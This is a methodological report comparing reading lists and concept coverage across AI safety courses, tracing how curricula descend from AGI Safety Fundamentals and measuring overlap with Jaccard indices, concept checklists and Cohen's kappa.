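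Sixteen of the 17 works are on *Spring 2025*, and 15 are on MAIA's list. These two student lists share 27 works, including runs of the same older titles, so they probably have a common source. If they were counted as one list, only five works would appear on three or more lists: *Constitutional AI*, the Langosco paper, the essay on control, Carlsmith's report and the weak-to-strong paper. The apparent common literature therefore depends a good deal on the overlap between these two lists.

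### How the dates affect the comparison

All 17 works date from 2020 to 2024. *Spring 2025* and Princeton were compiled too early to include most of the newer literature, and the MATS list is older still, so the lack of later works does not mean they are less important. The July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* is on two of the four newest lists, MAIA's and BlueDot's. It argues that reading a model's written reasoning is a useful but fragile way to monitor the model.

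Publication dates especially affect the comparison between Redwood and MATS. Only about six of Redwood's 50 core readings had been published by the end of MATS's winter programme: *What failure looks like*, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Carlsmith's report, *AI Control*, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* and *Catching AIs Red-Handed*. MATS included two of the six as core readings, assigned a blog post about another and listed the essay on control as optional. The Jaccard index of 0.03 obscures this overlap because it also counts about 44 newer texts that MATS had little or no chance to choose.

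Two designers working two years apart therefore agreed on much of the older material that Redwood still considers worth reading. But six works are a very small sample, and Redwood's author selected ideas that they and their colleagues use regularly. Ronny Fernandez, the MATS list's main author, tried to be somewhat impartial and included material he disagreed with.

### Merging different versions of the same work

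MATS assigns a blog post about the *AI Control* paper, while the other lists assign the paper itself. The strict rule does not match the post with the paper. Harvard assigns the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, while MAIA assigns OpenAI's blog post about it. The loose rule matches both pairs.

A broader rule would also merge different texts about the same result or argument, including those by other people. Applying it to the core readings produces four further matches:

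- The post on specification gaming and a video on the same idea in BlueDot's first unit
- Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* and *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, both about people gradually losing control to AI
- The scenario *AI 2027*, on Redwood's list, and the video about it that MAIA assigns, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*
- A post by Evan Hubinger on inner alignment, on the MATS list, and Robert Miles's video explaining the same problem, on MAIA's

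The table compares the rules for the same six lists. A work shared by three lists counts three times in the second column, once for each pair.

| Readings and matching rule | Shared works, added over 15 pairs | Average Jaccard index | Works on three or more lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, strict | 18 | 0.021 | 2 |
| Core, loose | 22 | 0.027 | 2 |
| Core, same result merged | 27 | 0.034 | 4 |
| Core and optional, strict | 84 | 0.035 | 9 |

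Merging increases the overlap, but the core readings still mostly differ under every rule. Under the broadest rule, *AI Control* appears on four lists, and the control essay, specification gaming, and Christiano's two essays each appear on three.

The broadest rule is the hardest to apply consistently. *Spring 2025* assigns an essay about AI speeding up AI research, and Redwood assigns several texts about whether that would cause an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress. The claims are related, but one can accept the first and reject the second, so they are counted separately here, though another researcher could reasonably merge them.

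One person matched the readings by hand in a single pass and nobody checked the matches, so the totals could be off by a few. Errors would need to be very common to change the main result, since doubling the number of strict matches between core readings would still leave the average Jaccard index below 0.05.

If optional readings count as well, the loose rule raises the number of works on three or more of the seven lists from 17 to 20. Two of the additions are the original 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the InstructGPT paper. Each is on four lists (Harvard's, Princeton's, MAIA's and *Spring 2025*), though the universities list the papers and the student groups list the corresponding blog posts. The third is research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, which is on Redwood's, MAIA's and BlueDot's lists.

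### University courses do not form a separate group

Harvard and Princeton share four works, all well-known papers: *Constitutional AI*, the InstructGPT paper, the 2017 paper on human preferences, and Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralization. Harvard shares five works with Redwood, while Princeton shares 16 with *Spring 2025* and 12 with MAIA. These counts don't suggest that university courses resemble one another more than they resemble courses run by nonprofits and student groups.

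The averages agree, with optional readings included and under the strict rule:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and Princeton | 1 | 0.03 |
| One university course and one nonprofit or student list | 10 | 0.02 |
| Two nonprofit or student lists | 10 | 0.04 |

The higher figure for nonprofits and student groups comes largely from *Spring 2025* and MAIA. Without that pair, their average falls to 0.03.

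The university lists differ from the student lists partly in format. The four papers that Harvard and Princeton share also appear on both student lists, two of them as blog posts. Under the loose rule, Harvard therefore shares four works with each of the other three lists.

The courses do differ in subject, however. Princeton's session on monitoring and control uses research from control engineering, such as methods that override an autonomous system's action when it would be unsafe. It includes none of the AI control texts that Redwood and the student groups assign. Princeton suggests law review articles, a court case and economics papers for its governance sessions, while Redwood's governance week covers company decision-making and competition between the United States and China. MAIA's governance week was not counted, but it covers tort law, as Princeton does, so a fuller list might contain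 more overlap on governance.

Harvard's nine core readings also include two papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek, on improving models' mathematics and reasoning, that are on no other list here. They suit a course that begins with how developers build current models better than an introduction for people considering a career in AI safety.

This comparison includes only one pair of university courses, so it cannot support a general claim about universities. The Harvard figures cover three sessions and omit others, including one on interpretability, a topic for which Princeton suggests 32 texts. Five matches in that session would raise the two universities' index from 0.03 to 0.06 if neither list changed length. That would be higher than the index for any pairing of a university with a nonprofit or student list, except Princeton with *Spring 2025*.

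## Courses copied from one another and courses that build on one another

*Spring 2025* and MAIA's list have more readings in common than any other pair, and both descend from AGI Safety Fundamentals. Counting related lists like these as independent exaggerates agreement. But a course that builds on another may leave out texts that students already know, which makes the two courses look less alike than they are.

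### How AGISF became BlueDot's course

Ngo's course had eight weeks of readings followed by a project. Groups of four to six people met with a facilitator for 90 minutes each week. The first half of the course covered the arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and the second half technical proposals. The comparisons below use the edition before the February 2023 run as the baseline.

BlueDot's *AI Alignment (2023)* kept most of the structure. BlueDot later revised the course again, and TAISI, the Toronto fellowship, reproduced almost all of that version in 2025. I matched the topics in the table by their titles. A dash means no week or unit has the topic in its title.

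| AGISF, before February 2023 | BlueDot, 2023 | BlueDot's later course, as copied in Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to machine learning | Introduction to machine learning | Introduction to large language models |
| Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence | – |
| Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence; goal misgeneralisation | Introduction to AI alignment |
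| Threat models and types of solutions | – | – |
| Learning from humans | – | Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback |
| Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Task decomposition; adversarial techniques | Scalable oversight |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability |
| – | – | Robustness, unlearning and control |
| Agent foundations, governance and careers | A unit on each | Technical governance; contributing to AI safety |

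In about three years the course lost its week on artificial general intelligence and its material on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an AI embedded in the world could reason, and gained a week that includes control. Courses copied from the same source can therefore differ a lot, depending on when each copy was made. This helps explain why BlueDot's current Technical AI Safety course shares only one core reading with *Spring 2025*, although both derive from AGISF.

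Topic titles can also suggest a link that nobody has stated. CASI's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025), at Carnegie Mellon, covered RLHF, scalable oversight, "Robustness, Unlearning, and Control", and mechanistic interpretability, in that order. BlueDot's later course has the same topics in the same order. Few designers would independently group robustness, unlearning and control in one session, so a common source is likely, but the readings may still differ.

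### How student groups adapted it

Student groups at Harvard and MIT ran their own version of AGISF and then published it. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes a two-hour weekly meeting in which participants did all the core readings, alternating between silent reading and discussion. The organisers chose shorter texts, usually of 20 minutes or less, and dropped the projects, governance and inverse reinforcement learning (a method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour). Ngo helped with the changes, and the AGISF website hosted the result. The organisers recommended this version to other in-person groups, so its changes could spread to more courses.

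MAIA still uses the name "AI Safety Fundamentals" and still confines the work to meetings. The origin of *Spring 2025* is harder to trace because the document doesn't name an organiser.

The introduction to machine learning in *Spring 2025* repeats much of Ngo's wording. *Spring 2025* also refers readers to a "Learn More section at the end of this curriculum", but only Ngo's document has that section. Both misspell the lecturer Hado van Hasselt's name as "von Hasselt" and assign his video from 2:00 to 1:02:10. Shared mistakes are good evidence of copying because two people seldom make the same ones independently.

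The organiser was probably the Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC). *CAIAC Papers Week 1* (2025), by a participant in the club's technical fellowship, covers six readings that all appear in the same order in the first week of *Spring 2025*. The participant also read the same sections of the two papers that *Spring 2025* assigns only in part. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* also advertised an eight-week programme for spring 2025 with a "Week 0" of introductory material. But the participant's notes date from September, so another group could have written the list and Columbia could have borrowed it later.

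Columbia probably received the curriculum through Harvard. Its description of the fellowship is nearly identical to the one in *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, a page that AISST, the Harvard student group, used to recruit for summer 2024. Both list "eliciting latent knowledge" (getting a model to reveal what it knows) as a topic. *Spring 2025* includes that topic only in an optional reading, which suggests that Columbia copied the description without adapting it to the reading list.

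An earlier Columbia group, the effective altruism group CUEA, had borrowed directly from AGISF. By this report's count, at least 12 of the required readings in CUEA's syllabus are on Ngo's list. CUEA also reused Ngo's description of the project's purpose but changed "AGI safety" to "AGI alignment or governance". It set out to cover arguments against the importance of AI safety work and added a text on Chinese AI policy.

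Student groups also copy from one another without BlueDot's involvement. The spring 2026 syllabus from AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, repeats much of the introduction to the autumn 2024 syllabus by BAIST (2024), Brown University's group, and lists the same six resources on machine learning. Five of the six also appear in the introductory week of *Spring 2025*. Two of those five are not individual entries on Ngo's list, so Brown and Columbia probably both drew on a later edition of it.

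BASIS, another student group, said it had adopted its policy fellowship curriculum from Harvard's student team and added material from its own leaders. Three of its four readings for the week on the foundations of AI are also in the first week of the policy syllabus by AISST (2025). Both groups tell participants to watch the first 12.5 minutes of the same video. But BASIS allows 21 minutes for a paper on AI and national security, while Harvard assigns only the executive summary. BASIS also adds an opening week on the difference between AI safety and AI security.

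### Correcting for course families

Suppose ten curricula include six from one family and four unrelated ones. A work appears on all six of the family's lists and on one of the others:

Share of lists = 7/10 = 70%

If the six copied the work from a common source, only one designer chose it for the whole family. There are then five independent sources, and two of them include the work:

Share of independent sources = 2/5 = 40%

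Copying also inflates averages over pairs. Ten lists make 45 pairs, 15 of them within the family. If each pair within the family has a Jaccard index of 0.5 and every other pair has 0.03, the average is 0.19. Counting the family as one list lowers the average to 0.03.

The correction needs a further rule for works that only some members of a family include. One option is to count the family in full if any member lists the work. Another is to give the family partial credit:

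Corrected share = (sum, over all sources, of the share of that source's lists that include the work) / (number of sources)

A list unrelated to any other counts as its own source. If only three of the six related courses in the example included the work, that family would count as half a source, and the corrected share would be (0.5 + 1)/5, or 30%. This partial credit suits families whose members have revised their lists, because a work that half of them dropped has less support than one that all of them kept.

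Three of the seven lists compared earlier descend from AGISF: *Spring 2025*, MAIA and BlueDot. Treating them as one family leaves five sources. With optional readings included, the results for the five works that stayed on three or more lists when the two student lists were merged are (own calculation):

| Work | Share of 7 lists | Share of 5 sources, any member counts | Share of 5 sources, partial credit |
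|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* | 57% | 60% | 53% |
| *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 57% | 60% | 53% |
| Carlsmith's report on scheming | 43% | 60% | 60% |
| *Weak-to-strong generalization* | 43% | 40% | 33% |

After the correction, the number of works that at least three sources include falls from 17 to four. Part of the fall comes from having fewer sources, since three out of five is a stricter requirement than three out of seven. But the correction also changes which works look central. Carlsmith's report looks more central because Redwood, MATS and Harvard chose it and no member of the family did. No core reading appears in more than two of the sources.

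The family boundaries are also a judgement. Redwood, Harvard and Princeton count as separate sources here, but their designers may have read AGISF or known people who taught it. If so, there are fewer than five independent sources.

### When a small overlap hides a shared foundation

MATS treated the AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF) alignment course, BlueDot's successor to AGISF, as a prerequisite for its winter 2023–24 strategy list. MATS organisers intended the list to address a weakness they had noticed in the previous fellows, who wrote good research plans but explained less well how their research would reduce risk.

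Suppose an introductory course assigns 40 readings and an advanced one assigns 30, with two in common. The Jaccard index of their assigned readings is 2/68, or 0.03, which looks like near-total disagreement. But the advanced students should have already read the introductory material. If those readings are added to the advanced list, it grows to 68 works, including all 40 from the introductory course, and the index rises to 40/68, or 0.59. This higher figure compares what graduates of the two courses should have read.

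The higher figure depends on the prerequisite, and MATS said only that fellows "should have completed" the course, which leaves open how many had. Recommending a whole course also shows weaker support for each reading than choosing the texts individually, because the MATS organisers could have thought the AISF course a good introduction overall while disliking several of its texts.

A designer who assumes earlier reading may still repeat important texts. MATS noted beside one governance reading that many fellows might have already read it and that it could be worth rereading. This repetition shows more about the designer's priorities than a match between two introductory courses does, because the designer included the text despite thinking students may already know it.

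The Irvine group considers people for membership if they complete BlueDot's course or read about half of the group's own list. It treats the two as substitutes, so one would expect them to share material. A small overlap between them would be harder to explain than one between a course and its prerequisite.

### A course designed not to copy

*I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes Phil 122, a philosophy course at Queens College, City University of New York. The instructor wanted an alternative introduction that "doesn't just copy the AISF curriculum". The course combined philosophy, AI safety, and the study of science and technology in society. It did not assume any knowledge of AI, or necessarily of philosophy.

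The autumn 2023 syllabus has 34 required entries over 15 weeks (own count). Students began with a standard AI textbook and chapters from a popular book on machine learning. They later read David Chalmers on the singularity and on whether language models could be conscious, Daniel Dennett on consciousness, and Sheila Jasanoff on risk and responsibility. Another week covered whether people owe anything to future generations. Technical alignment had one week and one reading, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

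Under a strict matching rule, only two of the 34 entries match a text on Ngo's list (own count): the introductory video on neural networks and Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance, which Ngo listed as optional. A looser rule adds Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", which Ngo assigned as a book chapter.

The instructor set out to avoid copying and found mostly different texts, but the authors overlap more. Ten of the entries are by Bostrom, Dafoe, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Stuart Armstrong or Joe Carlsmith, all of whom also appear on Ngo's list (own count). The instructor planned to recommend the AISF course near the end of term, so they were not rejecting its contents. The audience was also different, and a philosophy class would probably have needed other readings even if its instructor had been happy to copy.

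By spring 2025 the course description had a somewhat more technical emphasis. *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025* (Angelou, 2025) described the course's subject as the "theoretical and technical challenges" of making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, but kept the questions about ethics and responsibility for the future.

### Whether copying counts as endorsement

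One could object that the family correction discards evidence. Teachers in every subject reuse good material, and a group that adopts a list has at least decided that it is good enough to teach. The Harvard and MIT organisers also ran the readings with students, revised the list after feedback and recommended it to others. Counting their group and Ngo as a single source gives the organisers' judgement no weight.

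But some groups had more practical reasons. TAISI said it reproduced BlueDot's course for "ease of access". Copying also saves volunteers, who have limited time, the work of choosing every reading themselves. An organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, wrote in *I made an AI safety fellowship what I wish I knew* that running an eight-week course took about 150 hours even with BlueDot's materials.

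Reading lists can also spread through social ties. The MIT and Harvard student groups hold joint retreats every semester, and MAIA runs machine learning bootcamps with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local nonprofit. A common funder might also lead groups to use the same list if they believed that a familiar curriculum would help them win grants. Testing this would require grant records and a comparison with groups without that funding.

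The Harvard and MIT organisers' evidence is mostly about the format. They thought comprehension and discussion improved when people read during meetings. Harvard participants rated the programme 8.6 out of 10, but about 40% of participants dropped out and only about 65% answered the final survey. A rating of the whole programme also cannot show whether the texts were the right ones.

The changes that adapters make are better evidence, because a group that copies everything may not have considered each text, whereas a group that replaces several readings and keeps one has probably compared them. Of the 36 different core works in weeks 1 to 7 of Ngo's list, *Spring 2025* keeps seven as core, makes six optional and drops 23 (own count, loose rule). It also promotes five of Ngo's optional readings to core. It drops all four readings on agent foundations, the chapter from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*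 and the essay on an intelligence explosion.

These figures don't show who made each change, because Ngo's successors at BlueDot or the Harvard group may have dropped a text years before it could reach Columbia. *Spring 2025* lists 13 core readings with dates of 2022 or earlier, and 12 of them are somewhere on Ngo's list (own count), so its compilers added newer work but seldom looked for older texts that Ngo had missed. Even one of the new governance readings, a primer on safety standards, comes from the AGISF website. The reference to a missing section also suggests that nobody reviewed the introduction closely. But a note beside *Sleeper Agents* reads "still determining which sections", so the organisers were making choices about at least some of the readings.

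MAIA selected readings more actively for its 2026 weeks on outer and inner alignment. Of the eight core readings, two were core on Ngo's list, one was optional there, and five are newer works from 2023 to 2025 (own count). MAIA moved OpenAI's post on learning from human preferences and Jacob Steinhardt's essay on the strange ways that machine learning systems may fail from core to recommended, but kept *Specification gaming* as core. Keeping it is better evidence of endorsement than Toronto's wholesale copy, because MAIA was replacing other readings from the same period. The best test would be to ask the organisers which alternatives they considered for each text they kept, and whether they would still choose it if starting from an empty list.

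## Comparing the concepts taught with checklists

Two courses can both teach scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people struggle to judge) without sharing any readings. A concept checklist can detect this agreement. The researcher decides on a list of concepts, marks whether each course covers each one, and compares the marks.

### Writing the codebook and marking the courses

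The marks depend on a codebook, which defines each concept and lists what counts as evidence of it. For AI control, this evidence might include a unit, an exercise set or a text mainly about using a possibly subversive model safely, but not a general remark that people should stay in charge of AI.

The researcher also has to decide which concepts belong on the list. Psychologists have taken them from textbooks. *Identifying Core Concepts in Introductory Psychology* drew 2,742 different terms from six textbooks and had 45 instructors each rate the terms from three chapters. Alignment courses rely on papers and essays more than textbooks, so a checklist for them has to come mostly from the courses' own topics. A list made this way favours the courses that the researcher read first.

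Two people should then mark every course independently. If they discuss a course before marking it, their agreement shows little about whether the codebook is clear. They can settle their differences after measuring how often they disagreed.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of marks on which the two coders match. It can flatter them, because two coders who both mark most concepts as present will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

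Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of matches that would occur if each coder kept their own overall rate of "present" marks but placed them at random.

Suppose two coders each mark ten concepts in four courses, which makes 40 marks per coder. Each marks 30 as present, and they agree on 34:

| | Second coder: present | Second coder: absent |
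|---|---|---|
| First coder: present | 27 | 3 |
| First coder: absent | 3 | 7 |

Observed agreement = 34/40 = 0.85

Expected agreement = (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.625

Kappa = (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.60

The coders therefore agreed on 85% of the marks but achieved only 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa falls sharply when nearly every mark is the same. If each coder had marked 36 of the 40 as present and they still agreed on 34, expected agreement would be 0.82 and kappa only 0.17. This is likely to happen with a checklist of well-known alignment concepts, because most courses will cover most of them. If both coders mark everything as present, the formula divides zero by zero. It is therefore best to calculate kappa over all the courses together and report it with the raw agreement and each coder's number of "present" marks.

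### What syllabus studies in related subjects found

In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) examined 115 syllabi from university technology ethics courses and found that the topics varied widely. Because the study predates ChatGPT, it is now mainly of historical value, but later researchers have used the same approach on newer subjects.

One of these subjects is software engineering with AI tools, which is about as unsettled as alignment. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 US university courses, selected from a March 2026 search for public course materials. Eighteen of the courses published their topics, and the researchers extracted 211 topic entries from the materials of all 23.

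Three coders labelled 93 of the entries over three rounds, comparing their labels and refining the definitions after each round. Once Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two coders, reached 0.80, they divided the remaining 118 entries among themselves. This saved time, but readers have to assume that the coders were as consistent when working alone. For the courses' learning objectives, they instead discussed every label until they agreed, so there is no figure for how often they would have differed without discussion.

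The most common topic, the fundamentals of AI and machine learning, appeared in 12 of the 18 courses. Testing and agentic development (delegating work to AI agents) each appeared in ten, and prompting in nine. The other 22 of the 26 topics each appeared in fewer than half of the courses (own count from the published table). The researchers concluded that the subject does not yet have a standard curriculum.

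Part of the agreement in a checklist study can come from how researchers choose the courses. Geng and colleagues included only courses that required students to use generative AI for graded software engineering tasks, so they rightly did not count that shared requirement as a finding. The same problem would arise in a study of alignment courses if researchers searched for courses using the terms on their own checklist.

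### Using a language model as a coder

Andrews and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to analyse their 24 syllabi on fairness and ethics, 18 graduate and six undergraduate. The model scored each syllabus from 0 to 3 on 20 criteria and looked for themes across the whole set.

The model was unreliable at simple counting. Given a general prompt, it reported more syllabi than the dataset contained, even though the researchers had chosen a setting meant to reduce invented output. Looser prompts also produced words such as "many" and "several" instead of numbers. The researchers wrote a much more specific prompt and checked the model's counts by hand.

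The paper says that the six undergraduate courses focused largely on ethics and gives a count of two, which is 33%, but later says that 50% of them discussed ethics. The model found a focus on fairness in only ten of the 18 graduate courses, which is surprisingly few given that the sample came partly from searches for courses on fairness. Some of the courses were mainly about law or privacy, but the model may also have missed relevant material.

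The scores also depended on whether the prompt told the model to act as an instructor, a department chair, an internal evaluator or an external evaluator. The "chair" gave markedly lower scores than the "instructor" on several criteria, such as the accessibility of resources. These four sets of scores cannot replace scores from independent coders, because they all come from one model and may share its errors. A better test would be to have a person score a random sample of the courses without seeing the model's scores, and then to calculate kappa between the two sets of scores.

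The most common main reading was Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, used in four courses, or 17% (own calculation). It was followed by *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in three courses, and Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, in two. If the model's count is right, more than half of the graduate courses focused on fairness, so the courses agreed more on this broad theme than on a textbook.

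### A scan of AI safety courses

The closest published comparison of AI safety courses comes from Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They reviewed public syllabi and course pages before designing their own course in Japan, and called the review "illustrative rather than exhaustive". Across the university courses they observed "a consistent three-part spine":

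- Capability grounding, which covers core machine learning and generative models
- Safety concepts, including robustness, adversarial vulnerabilities, interpretability and alignment
- Evaluation work, in which students design tests, analyse failures and propose ways to reduce the risks

Their table doesn't mark courses on these three parts. It records level, orientation, teaching and assessment methods, and whether the course includes structured technical safety practice, such as adversarial testing or replicating papers:

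| Course or provider | Orientation | Technical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Technical safety | Yes |
| Princeton COS597Q | Technical alignment | Limited |
| UC Berkeley's student-led introduction | Introduction with light hands-on work | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 | Trustworthy machine learning | Yes |
| MIT's ethics courses | Ethics and governance | Limited |
| BlueDot Impact | Alignment and governance | Partial |
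| University of Tokyo, AI & Social Justice | Ethics and social justice | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba, Human-Centered AI | Human-centred AI | Limited or varies |
| Tokyo and Kyoto workshops and seminars | Governance and philosophy | Limited |

According to the text, the table marks the six courses outside Japan "Yes" or "Partial–Yes" for technical practice, but the table marks Princeton and MIT "Limited", which its legend defines as little or no such practice.

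The table is probably right about MIT, where students mostly discuss cases and write essays. Princeton is harder to settle because the text and the table conflict. According to the text, students in the Princeton seminar complete coding projects that replicate or extend technical safety papers, which would count as practice under the legend. The table lists only readings, seminar presentations and a final talk. Two independent coders with a codebook would probably have found this conflict before publication.

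It also weakens Tan and colleagues' contrast with Japan. If the table is right, two of the six foreign entries have as little technical practice as the Japanese ones. The spine is plausible, but its parts are so broad that very different courses could fit it.

### What psychology textbooks have in common

Psychology is an older field than AI alignment, yet Zechmeister and Zechmeister (2000) found that few glossary terms appeared in all the introductory textbooks they compared.

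Later studies with more books reached similar results. Proctor and Williams (2006), in *Frequently Cited Concepts in Current Introduction to Psychology Textbooks*, compared the glossaries of 33 textbooks. They reduced 6,826 different terms to 4,902 by merging synonyms and abbreviations, such as "unconditioned stimulus" and "US". Of these, 428 appeared in at least half of the books and 33 appeared in every book. The most complete book included 87.5% of the 428.

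Slade and Gurung (2024), in *Not Quite on the Same Page*, had two trained readers go through five widely used textbooks page by page instead of relying on glossaries. The results were close to those of the earlier research:

| | Proctor and Williams | Slade and Gurung |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 33 | 5 |
| Different terms | 4,902 | 3,878 |
| In every textbook | 33 (0.7%) | 154 (4%) |
| In only one textbook | Not given | 2,766 (71%) |

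The size of the "core" also depends heavily on the threshold used. Griggs, Bujak-Johnson and Proctor (2004), in *Using Common Core Vocabulary in Text Selection and Teaching the Introductory Course*, found 415 terms in more than half of the textbooks they examined but only 155 in at least 80%.

Introductory psychology textbooks agree on subjects but differ in vocabulary. Proctor and Williams noted that the books have similar or even identical chapter titles, so these figures don't mean that psychologists disagree about what to teach beginners. Glossaries also omit terms that the books surely discuss. "Memory" was in only 73% of the 33 glossaries and "language" in 67%.

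A checklist with thousands of narrow terms would show little agreement even in a mature field, so low agreement on narrow terms is weak evidence that alignment is an immature field. A term's absence from a glossary or course page also doesn't show that students never learn about it.

### Twelve concepts in six alignment courses

The table below applies a short checklist to BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course, ARENA, MAIA, Harvard's CS 2881R, Princeton's COS 598A, and the course that Tan and colleagues taught. It omits the MATS reading list because that list assumes an earlier introductory course, so its gaps would be misleading.

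ARENA's five chapters cover neural network fundamentals, the inner workings of transformers, reinforcement learning, evaluations of language models, and alignment science. In the transformer chapter, participants build a transformer, train probes to detect deception, and study sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The reinforcement learning chapter includes RLHF. In the evaluations chapter, participants design tests for a tendency such as power-seeking and build simple AI agents. The alignment science chapter includes emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways too.

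The Japanese course has no coding. Its 35 students met once a week for three and a half hours, over seven weeks in 2024. They studied machine learning and generative models, then alignment, and then worked in teams on a report that identified a risk, proposed ways to test for it and suggested mitigations.

A course gets a "Yes" if it has a unit, session, exercise set or stated learning objective on the concept, or lists a text mainly about it. Optional texts count. Ambiguous cases stay blank, as Geng and colleagues did with unclear assessment features. The marks for BlueDot, MAIA and Harvard rely partly on the incomplete reading lists described earlier. A single coder made all 72 marks for this reference in October 2026, so no kappa can be calculated.

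| Concept | BlueDot | ARENA | MAIA | Harvard | Princeton | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 5 |
| Training on AI feedback | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Badly specified rewards | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Goal misgeneralization and inner alignment | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Scheming and deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | 4 |
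| Scalable oversight | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | 3 |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| AI control | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | 3 |
| Evaluations for dangerous behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | 4 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | 2 |
| Governance and company safety policies | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| AI speeding up AI research | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 2 |
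| Total | 11 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 48 |

Only interpretability is marked for all six courses. Four other concepts are marked for five courses each: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, badly specified rewards, and goal misgeneralization.

A "Yes" is stronger evidence that a course teaches a concept than a blank is that it doesn't. Princeton's session on inner alignment, for instance, may well include deception, but its subject alone doesn't establish that. The Japanese course lists "oversight" as a topic without specifying whether it means scalable oversight or ordinary human supervision. Some "Yes" marks also took judgement. BlueDot gets one for inner alignment because it assigns Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard, in which she argues that training might give a model goals its developers did not intend. Another coder could reasonably leave that cell blank.

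Dates explain at least one of the gaps. Princeton's course ran in spring 2025, before the July 2025 paper that argued for monitoring a model's reasoning.

The average Jaccard index over the 15 pairs of courses is 0.50 (own calculation), far above the 0.02 for core readings, although the two comparisons use slightly different courses. The higher figure is mostly a product of the checklist. On average, a course is marked as covering two thirds of the listed concepts. If each course covered a random two thirds of the list, two courses would both cover 4/9 of the concepts on average, and at least one of them would cover 8/9, which also gives an index of about 0.50. The average alone is therefore no evidence that these courses favour the same concepts within the list.

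Despite this result, the courses may still agree about alignment as a whole more than chance would predict. The twelve concepts come from a much larger set of ideas that a course on AI could teach, and most of the courses cover most of them, which is a form of agreement. Measuring it would require a checklist that also included concepts the courses might plausibly have covered but didn't.

The choice of concepts also favours some courses. MAIA has all twelve because the checklist resembles a broad reading course descended from AGISF. The Japanese course's learning objectives include privacy risks, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from). A checklist based on those objectives would give the Japanese course more marks.

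### Merging and splitting concepts

Merging the twelve concepts into six broader ones substantially changes the apparent agreement. The first combines training on human feedback with training on AI feedback. The second, misaligned goals, combines badly specified rewards, goal misgeneralization and scheming. The third combines scalable oversight, control and the monitoring of reasoning, and the fourth combines governance with AI speeding up AI research. Interpretability and evaluations stay as they are.

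| | Twelve concepts | Six broader concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for all six courses | 1 (8%) | 3 (50%) |
| Marked for at least five courses | 5 (42%) | 4 (67%) |
| "Yes" marks, out of all possible marks | 67% | 86% |

The courses are the same in both versions. "Training on feedback" gets six marks because it includes both the Japanese course, which discusses Constitutional AI, a method that uses AI feedback, and ARENA, which teaches RLHF. The two courses agree under this broader heading even though neither has a mark for the method the other covers.

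Splitting a row has the reverse effect. Governance has four marks, but the evidence for them differs. BlueDot has participants study a company's safety policy. MAIA and Princeton both cover law, and the Japanese course lists governance without giving details. If company policy and law were separate rows, the Japanese course would have no clear mark in either, and probably neither row would reach four marks.

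In the software engineering study, the evaluation and quality assurance theme contains four topics, which appear in ten, seven, six and four of the 18 courses. If these were merged into one topic, it would appear in at least ten courses and possibly all 18, depending on how much the sets of courses covering each topic overlap (own calculation).

The right level of detail for a checklist depends on what the comparison is for. A programme that wants to know whether applicants have heard of RLHF needs narrow concepts, while a university checking whether its course omits a subject can use broad ones. The researcher should fix the level before marking any courses, because someone who chooses it afterwards can produce almost any result. Publishing both a narrow and a broad version, with the rule for grouping narrow concepts into broad ones, lets readers see how much the choice matters.

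### What a mark leaves out

A mark shows that a course covers a concept, but not how much time it spends on it. ARENA and the Japanese course are both marked "Yes" for interpretability, but ARENA covers it in its largest chapter, while the Japanese course includes it among several topics in its last weeks and has no programming. An ARENA graduate should be able to train a probe, but a student in the Japanese course may only be able to explain why probes are useful.

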